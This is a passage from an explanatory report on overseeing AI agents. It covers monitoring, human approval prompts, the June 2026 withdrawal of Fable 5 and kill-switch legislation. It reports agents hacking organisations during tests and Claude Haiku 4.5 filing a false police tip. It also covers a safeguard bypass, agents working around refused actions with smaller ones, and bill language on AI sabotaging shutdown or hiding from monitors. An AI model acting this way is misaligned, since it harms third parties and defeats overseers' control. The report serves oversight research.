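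The human response failed as well as detection. On 27 June, people received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue. In the delay formula, the time to decide had become the larger problem. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders who get the most serious kind of alert must now pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

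False alarms also hindered the investigation. According to the security company Truesec, Hugging Face asked commercial AI tools to help analyse the attack, but their safety filters treated the attack data as suspicious and blocked the requests. Requests from a defender studying an attack can closely resemble those from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own systems instead.

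### Incidents that nobody was looking for

OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to check its own records. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The break-ins happened during security exercises, the earliest in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Nobody had searched the existing records for break-ins before this review, and Anthropic announced the cases at the end of July.

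In another Claude incident from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune and Anthropic reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. It took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Agents routinely fill in web forms. A security tool that watches for stolen credentials or network scans would not flag this, and a check on the tool call would have to establish that the website was real and the information false. A simpler rule that bars an agent under test from submitting anything to an outside website unless the test requires it would have been enough here. After finding this and similar cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

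### Privacy and deleted records

The shop's sessions contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. A monitor that reads every session processes all of this information, and false alarms expose some of it to human reviewers. In the earlier example, reviewers would open about 5,000 harmless sessions a day with one stage of monitoring, and about 100 with two. Reducing false alarms protects customers' privacy and saves reviewers work. A host can also hide names and addresses until a reviewer has a reason to see them.

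Some business customers want the host to keep no data, and a host may agree to delete each request and reply as soon as it has answered. The host can still monitor output as it is produced, because this requires the data only for a moment. It can also check much of a session, since each request contains the conversation so far. But it loses the original text of anything the program has condensed or removed, and it may not be able to tell that seven separate conversations belong to one refund agent and its six sub-agents.

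Deleting session records mainly prevents the host from investigating past sessions. If police call in September about a tip from July, the host has no session to read. A host that discovers a new kind of attack can't check whether it happened last month. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs to learn when the behaviour had started, which it couldn't have done without stored records.

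One compromise is for the host to keep only the sessions its monitor flags, for a limited time. But it then deletes the harmful sessions the monitor missed, so it can't measure how many there were. It could also keep a small random sample, but if 10 in a million daily sessions are harmful, a 1% sample would contain one only about every ten days. Another option is to keep a record of each session without its text, such as the account, the time, the tools used and the monitor's score. That would be enough to notice an account with twelve warnings, but not to find out what its agent was doing.

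The shop can also keep the full log itself and run its own monitor on it. Its customers' messages then stay out of the host's long-term records, and the shop can hand over a session if something goes wrong. This depends on the shop being honest and paying attention, so it offers little protection when the shop itself misuses the model.

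## Pausing a run for human review

A monitor can pass a suspicious session to a person, but often only after the agent has acted. The agent program can also hold back a proposed tool call until a person approves or rejects it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this approval prompt the most common safeguard for agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The approval software works well, but the person's decision is the weaker part. Several experiments measured those decisions in 2026.

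### From tool call to decision

Suppose the shop requires a person's approval for any refund above €100, and a customer writes that her €600 coffee machine never arrived.

1. The model writes a tool call for a €600 refund.
2. Before running it, the agent program compares the call with the shop's rules and finds that it needs approval.
3. The program saves the record of the run and the pending call, gives the request an ID and ends its loop.
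4. It shows an employee the order, the amount and the customer's message.
5. She approves the refund, refuses it or asks for a change.
6. The program loads the saved run, pays the refund or records the refusal, and sends the updated record to the model.

No process has to keep running between steps 3 and 6, because everything the run needs is in storage. In the Strands Agents toolkit, the answer can arrive later and in a new session.

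Pausing one call doesn't necessarily pause the others. If the model requests five refunds in one reply and only one is above €100, Strands Agents can pay the other four while the employee decides. The shop usually wants this, but a suspicious €600 refund may be a reason to distrust the whole reply, so programmers can choose to hold all five.

When a call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the call's result, and the run continues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. After the €600 refund is refused, the agent could try six refunds of €100, none of which needs approval. The shop's rule should therefore apply to the total refunded on each order as well as to each call.

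Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, the documentation for another toolkit, describes two ways to resume a paused run. The person's answer can become the result of the tool call, or the tool can run again with its original inputs. Genkit rejects a restart if the inputs differ from those in the saved record, because otherwise a forged reply could turn an approved €60 refund into €6,000. An employee who wants to refund only €550 can instead send that amount as an answer. The model then writes a new call, and the program checks it against the rules like any other.

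### Long waits and missing answers

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes pauses for approval that can last months or years. In its sample code for expense claims, a request expires after 7 days. Another example sends a reminder after 4 hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. For sensitive operations, the program can require several approvers, and it rejects a second approval from the same person.

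The programmer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Cloudflare suggests escalating the request or rejecting it automatically. In Tallam's design, by contrast, the run continues when the time limit expires, so a missing answer counts as approval. If nobody answers a request to approve a refund, the program should reject it, because the customer can ask again.

Refusing permission in the middle of a task can cause harm. If the agent that moves customer addresses asks for permission halfway through a batch, a hundred addresses could be left partway through the move for a week, so it should ask between batches.

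Staff who cancel a run should also cancel its pending requests. Otherwise a colleague who doesn't know about the cancellation could restart the run by approving one.

### Checking again before acting

Suppose the refund request arrives on Friday evening and the employee approves it on Monday morning. Over the weekend, the coffee machine may have turned up, a colleague may have refunded the order by hand, or the shop may have blocked the agent, but her approval is based on the facts as of Friday. Before paying, the program should look up the order again, check that nobody has already refunded it and confirm that the agent still has permission to act. If something important has changed, it should ask her again.

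Saved state can interfere with this check. When someone approves an action by one of Cloudflare's coding agents, the program reruns the agent's code from the beginning but takes the results of completed calls from a log, so it doesn't repeat earlier payments. But an order lookup from Friday also returns Friday's answer, so the refund tool itself has to do the fresh check.

The program must also carry out exactly what the person approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend a new check if the inputs change after the review. Even if the inputs stay the same, the effect can change. For example, the agent could rewrite a script called "cleanup" after a person approves a command that runs it. The program can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of the script with the approval.

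### Which actions need a person

| Approach | When the person decides | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each tool call | Short or unfamiliar tasks | People get used to clicking "yes" |
| Approval by level of risk | Before the few calls that a rule or classifier selects | Long tasks with occasional dangerous steps | Nobody sees a dangerous call that the selection missed |
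| Review after the fact | When the work is finished | Drafts, code and other work that people can test and undo | Some harm may be irreversible, and mistakes can look convincing |

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers combine several forms of oversight. They set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it in real time and review the results.

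Claude Code moved from the first approach to the second during 2026. It used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement that sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier, reading and searching files, goes ahead automatically. So does the second, edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Everything else, including shell commands and connections to outside services, goes to a classifier that allows or blocks it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

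When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans in August.

Basing approval on risk works only if each rule covers a narrow set of actions. In a Strands Agents example, a user who answers "t" for "trust" instead of "y" gets no more prompts about deletions in that session. The prompt may have been about two old log files, but the answer also covers any customer records the agent deletes later. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people don't treat every deletion as equally risky.

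### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the largest dataset on human involvement in agents' actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

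People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, so the work that is hardest to get right gets less supervision per action. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Data from Claude Code support the second part of that explanation:

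| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, which don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The comparison is also between users with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

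Claude also paused on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the model's output, so they can't replace a rule in the agent program.

By the summer, many users had stopped reviewing individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

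A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives more direct evidence that switching off prompts does damage. It examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run a Python script called "setup" shows the script's name but not what its code will do.

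### How many dangerous actions reviewers catch

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

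Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests. But fatigue explains only the decline, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

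These testers would also have added little to the classifier. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused 6 of them, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic published this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. A developer looking at a command that would erase her company's database might pay more attention. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what employees wanted. In those misses, it often detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

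Reviewing finished work isn't much easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent before submitting the code.

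Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable cases. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide to success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results are a problem for the developers in Dhanorkar's study who treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

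Review does help in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how well people avoid dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, but they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes earlier systems in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. People can supply preferences and context that the agent lacks, but this is a different task from spotting a dangerous command among many harmless ones.

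### What older evidence adds

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it, long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in, one of the "ironies of automation". Dissanayake and colleagues summarise later work showing that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually reliable. This finding applies well to AI agents, because a reviewer who has seen an agent be right 999 times in a row has the same reason to relax. But the operators in that research had different jobs and often different kinds of information, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often reviewers will make mistakes on approval prompts.

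Consent dialogs on websites and computers are a closer match to approval prompts. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research in which people tended to accept dialogs that resembled ones they already knew. An approval prompt with the same layout and green button every time encourages the same habit.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that such policies can backfire. If people can't oversee an algorithm as the policy assumes, he argued, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its problems. Government officials deciding individual cases are in a different position from an employee approving refunds every thirty seconds, but the incentive is similar. A shop that can point to an "approve" button may feel less need to limit what its agent can pay out.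 With agents, though, ordinary code can enforce many of the limits without relying on anyone's judgement.

Aviation provides an example of people not stopping when a rule says they should. Airlines set criteria for a stable approach to a runway, such as speed and height, and generally require pilots to abandon an unstable approach and go around for another try. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

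These pilots are trained professionals who know the rule and whose own lives are at risk, so better training and higher stakes may not be enough to make reviewers refuse. The comparison is imperfect, because pilots are judging an approach they are flying themselves and a go-around has drawbacks of its own. AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, reported that the study also found problems with how management oversaw go-arounds, so the 3% doesn't measure individual judgement alone. The most important difference is that an aircraft continues to descend unless the pilot acts, while a paused agent does nothing until someone approves. Approval prompts therefore have the safer default, but it doesn't help if the reviewer clicks "yes" out of habit.

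### Five reviewers for twenty agents

Even attentive reviewers need time to check each request. Suppose the shop runs 20 agents, and each asks for approval 30 times an hour. If each review takes 30 seconds, the 600 requests add up to five hours of work every hour, so the shop needs five full-time reviewers.

The general formula is

R = Aqt / 3,600

where A is the number of agents, q is the number of requests each one makes per hour, t is the number of seconds a review takes, and R is the number of reviewers working at any moment.

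Five reviewers is the bare minimum and leaves no time for breaks or busy periods. If requests arrive at random, a team working at full capacity will keep falling further behind. With a sixth reviewer, the average wait before someone opens a request would be about 18 seconds, assuming that review times vary widely. Running the agents around the clock would take three shifts of this size.

The shop could save money by reviewing requests faster. At 8 seconds each, it would need only 1.3 reviewers on average, but they could do little more than read the amount. Half a minute is already little time to open an order, check the carrier's record and compare it with the customer's story.

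### Fewer, better-chosen and better-explained requests

People who favour human review reply, reasonably, that it fails when programs ask for review too often, about the wrong things and without giving enough information. They say programs should ask less often, about the right things, and give reviewers the information they need. The 2026 experiments test each part of that argument.

Asking for approval less often isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

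One group approved or refused every action. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the second group approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% for the first group.

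Part of this gap could come from the rules, since the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts. That can't explain all of it, because 60% of excessive actions still went ahead in the group with rules, even counting the actions that the rules settled automatically. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up. Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

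Asking people to review an agent's plan looks more promising than asking them to approve each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger, but the higher rate suggests that they think about plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users can edit a plan before approving it and can still intervene while the agent carries it out. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so the program running the agent still has to check individual actions.

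For long tasks, a few checks along the way can work better than one at the end. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps, a 30-step task has a 79% chance of containing at least one. A user who checks only at the end may have to redo all 30 steps, but checking every ten steps limits this to ten. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time, including the time spent finding and correcting errors. In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The experiment did not measure how many dangerous actions people stopped.

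Better explanations have the strongest experimental support. Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies individual invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step doesn't reveal the problem.

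The study divided 80 people among four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The last column below applies the median times to the shop's 600 requests an hour.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 2.7 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 3.9 |
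| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 6.4 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 5.5 |

Giving people more information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but it also doubled the time and the number of reviewers. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, each of these prompts led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

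The benefit in practice is probably smaller. These participants knew they were there to review, and half of the actions they reviewed were unsafe. Even with the basic prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe actions, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who each encountered one dangerous command in a session of ordinary work. The tasks were different, but the rarity of danger probably explains part of the gap. A clear but wrong explanation can also mislead reviewers, and Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice the error.

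Software did better at the same task. When the researchers let their monitor block actions without asking anyone, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. It completed 100 of its 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. The researchers suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending people the cases where it lacks evidence.

The shop could do the same. Fixed limits would block the largest and most suspicious refunds outright, and a classifier would check the rest. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. At that rate, 24 of the shop's 600 requests an hour would go to a person. One reviewer could spend two minutes on each and still have 12 minutes an hour free. But she would never see the dangerous requests that the classifier allowed, and false alarms among the 24 could get her into the habit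 of approving every request.

The shop can check whether that has happened by occasionally adding a fake dangerous request to her queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. Such tests may do little to keep her alert. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single trouble-free task came between the failure and the defect.

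## Shutting a model off for everyone

Stopping the refund agent solves the problem if the fault is in its settings. But if the fault is in the model, every other agent that uses the model may have it too, and the remedy is to withdraw the model. If the model is hosted, the developer and any cloud companies that also offer it must each withdraw it.

### How a developer withdraws a hosted model

Large developers run many copies of a model on many servers. Each request names the model it is for. A server at the entrance checks the customer's account and passes the request to a machine that has that model loaded. A full withdrawal has five parts:

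1. The entrance servers refuse new requests for the model. An agent makes a new request in every round of its loop, so it loses the model at its next step.
2. The developer lets replies in progress finish or cuts them off. It also has to end any loops on its own servers, including agents it hosts for customers.
3. Cloud companies that sell access to the model do the same on their servers.
4. The developer offers customers an earlier model.
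5. Staff unload the model from the servers but keep the weights and the logs. Without these, nobody could work out what went wrong or bring the model back. The developer should also limit who can load the weights, because anyone who can load them can start the model again.

A developer that shuts off a model can offer one of its earlier models as a replacement. It can return an error that names the replacement and let each customer switch, or it can redirect requests automatically. Redirecting avoids interrupting customers' work, but it also lets a misbehaving agent keep running, and the earlier model may have the same fault. If agents have been making unauthorised payments, returning an error is safer.

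### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later it withdrew both models for all users.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, called government officials on the evening of 11 June after its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. One official said the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 pm, the company was given 90 minutes but no details of the threat.

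The binding order came later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that it came from the Commerce Department. The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

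Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

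Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page, shows a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, but Fable 5 kept answering for more than an hour. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm that recommended an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Willison's account lost access within about a minute, so switching off access may explain little of the 4 hours and 38 minutes between the order and the cut-off. Talks with officials took up some of that time. The delay still matters to anyone hoping to stop a single runaway agent by withdrawing the model. At 2 refunds a second, the shop's agent could make 33,360 wrong refunds in that time, or about €1.3 million at €40 each.

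### What users lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At Anthropic's request, Amazon's cloud service revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in every region, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, switched customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working.

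In a post quoted in the trade publication CXM (2026), Alistair Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Few hospitals can have come to depend on the model within three days of its release, but the same order a year later would have done far more damage.

Moving to another model can cause problems. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, Kondratiuk (2026) describes running an important workflow on a backup model the next day. The prompts needed restructuring, the format of the tool calls didn't match, and one step did nothing without reporting an error. This is one person's experience, but with a silent failure like that, the refund agent might tell customers that their money was on its way when no refund had gone out. A deployer can find such problems in advance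 by running the backup model on test orders.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company believed it had already fixed the problem, but the National Security Agency and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, wanted more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

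Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. After nearly 19 days offline, Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the cloud companies' platforms.

The withdrawal may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. So a customer who followed the error message and switched to Opus 4.8 still had the capability that had alarmed the government.

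Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same issue. A US official said that the government had run its own tests, but Perez points out that the government disclosed no specific finding.

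The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide, including from resellers, in one evening. No law had required Anthropic to prepare for this. But it helped that the resellers cooperated and that Anthropic knew where the model was running. OpenAI had a harder time in July, when its shutdown of a family of research models at first missed one version.

### Who can order a withdrawal

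A developer can withdraw its own model at any time, if its contracts allow it. Perez found that the voluntary safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or withholding development or release in some circumstances, but make no provision for a model that is already running.

A government can ask a developer to restrict access to a model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that US officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest, although the request rested on voluntary agreements.

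Powers to compel a halt are rare. Of the forty laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation:

- Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no institution behind it.
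- Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies require a suspension themselves.
- The EU AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems, but leaves its use to private parties.

China's regulators can suspend AI services, mainly to control what the services publish. The United States has no federal law giving regulators this power, so the Commerce Department used export controls in June.

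### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The text published by Lieu's office would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky.

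The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what shutting a model down involves beyond stopping inference. It might mean unloading the model from every server, or ending the developer's own internal use.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would update these definitions every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt, and the bill doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people run.

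The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use any of the four capabilities after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
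- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Events during red-teaming (simulated attacks in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing" don't count. Developers need some exemption because they deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would otherwise have to report it every time they succeeded. But the July break-in at Hugging Face began as a structured test and ended on another company's servers, and OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied. Limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test environment would make clear that it doesn't cover such cases.

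The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order either. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, which doesn't clearly match any of the four triggers, and their work looks like structured testing. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) nevertheless cites the June order as a reason to pass the bill. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade measure that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

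The bill tells the department to consider requiring graduated measures, from throttling a system or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it, shutting it down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. An emergency order has to be "proportionate", but the Secretary doesn't have to try a milder measure first. The text is therefore weaker than Lieu's description of a graduated response, with restriction first and shutdown as a last resort.

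After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data on its operation), notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies compliance by audit or inspection, a check that few other measures include. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restoring the model.

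Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the maximum fine, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the system after defying an order for 25 days. The largest developers might be able to afford $20 million a day for a while.

### Rival measures and the bill's prospects

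As of early October, the bill was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, according to Perez. Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal on 12 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it before then.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two bills that other members of Congress introduced in September. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on the 15th, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of its backers, complains that nobody can see the agents running in US networks or verify who built them. Lieu's bill addresses a different problem, but an order to stop an agent is useless if nobody knows whose it is. Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced the AI Emergency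 Button Act on the 24th, with the stated aim of keeping humans in control of complex AI systems. There is also a Senate bill, S. 5417.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and, as his office's announcement put it, "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order can direct state agencies, but new duties on private developers generally require legislation. California's earlier bill to impose such duties, S.B. 1047, was vetoed.

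### What the EU AI Act leaves open

Three provisions of the EU AI Act cover stopping an AI system or model, and each makes a different party responsible. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Fable 5, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

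Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop button or order anyone else to use it. National authorities can act against a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling the system. But they may give the operator up to fifteen working days to comply, which is about as long as Fable 5 was offline. The provisions also aren't linked to one another. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the Act doesn't specify who should wind down the agents using it. The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, in which case these articles don't require the shop to have a stop button.

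A withdrawal limited to the EU would at least be easier to carry out than the June order, because a developer can estimate a user's location from an IP address but not their nationality.

### What stopped harmful systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how harmful AI systems stop. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he used 80 to develop his categories and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He set rules for resolving their disagreements before applying those rules to the whole collection, and decided the hard cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

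In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A withdrawal after the harm was complete didn't count. The other 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
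| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

A company can decide to withdraw its own product, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took down its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist messages. Government agencies can also order a product out of use. The US aviation regulator did this in 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

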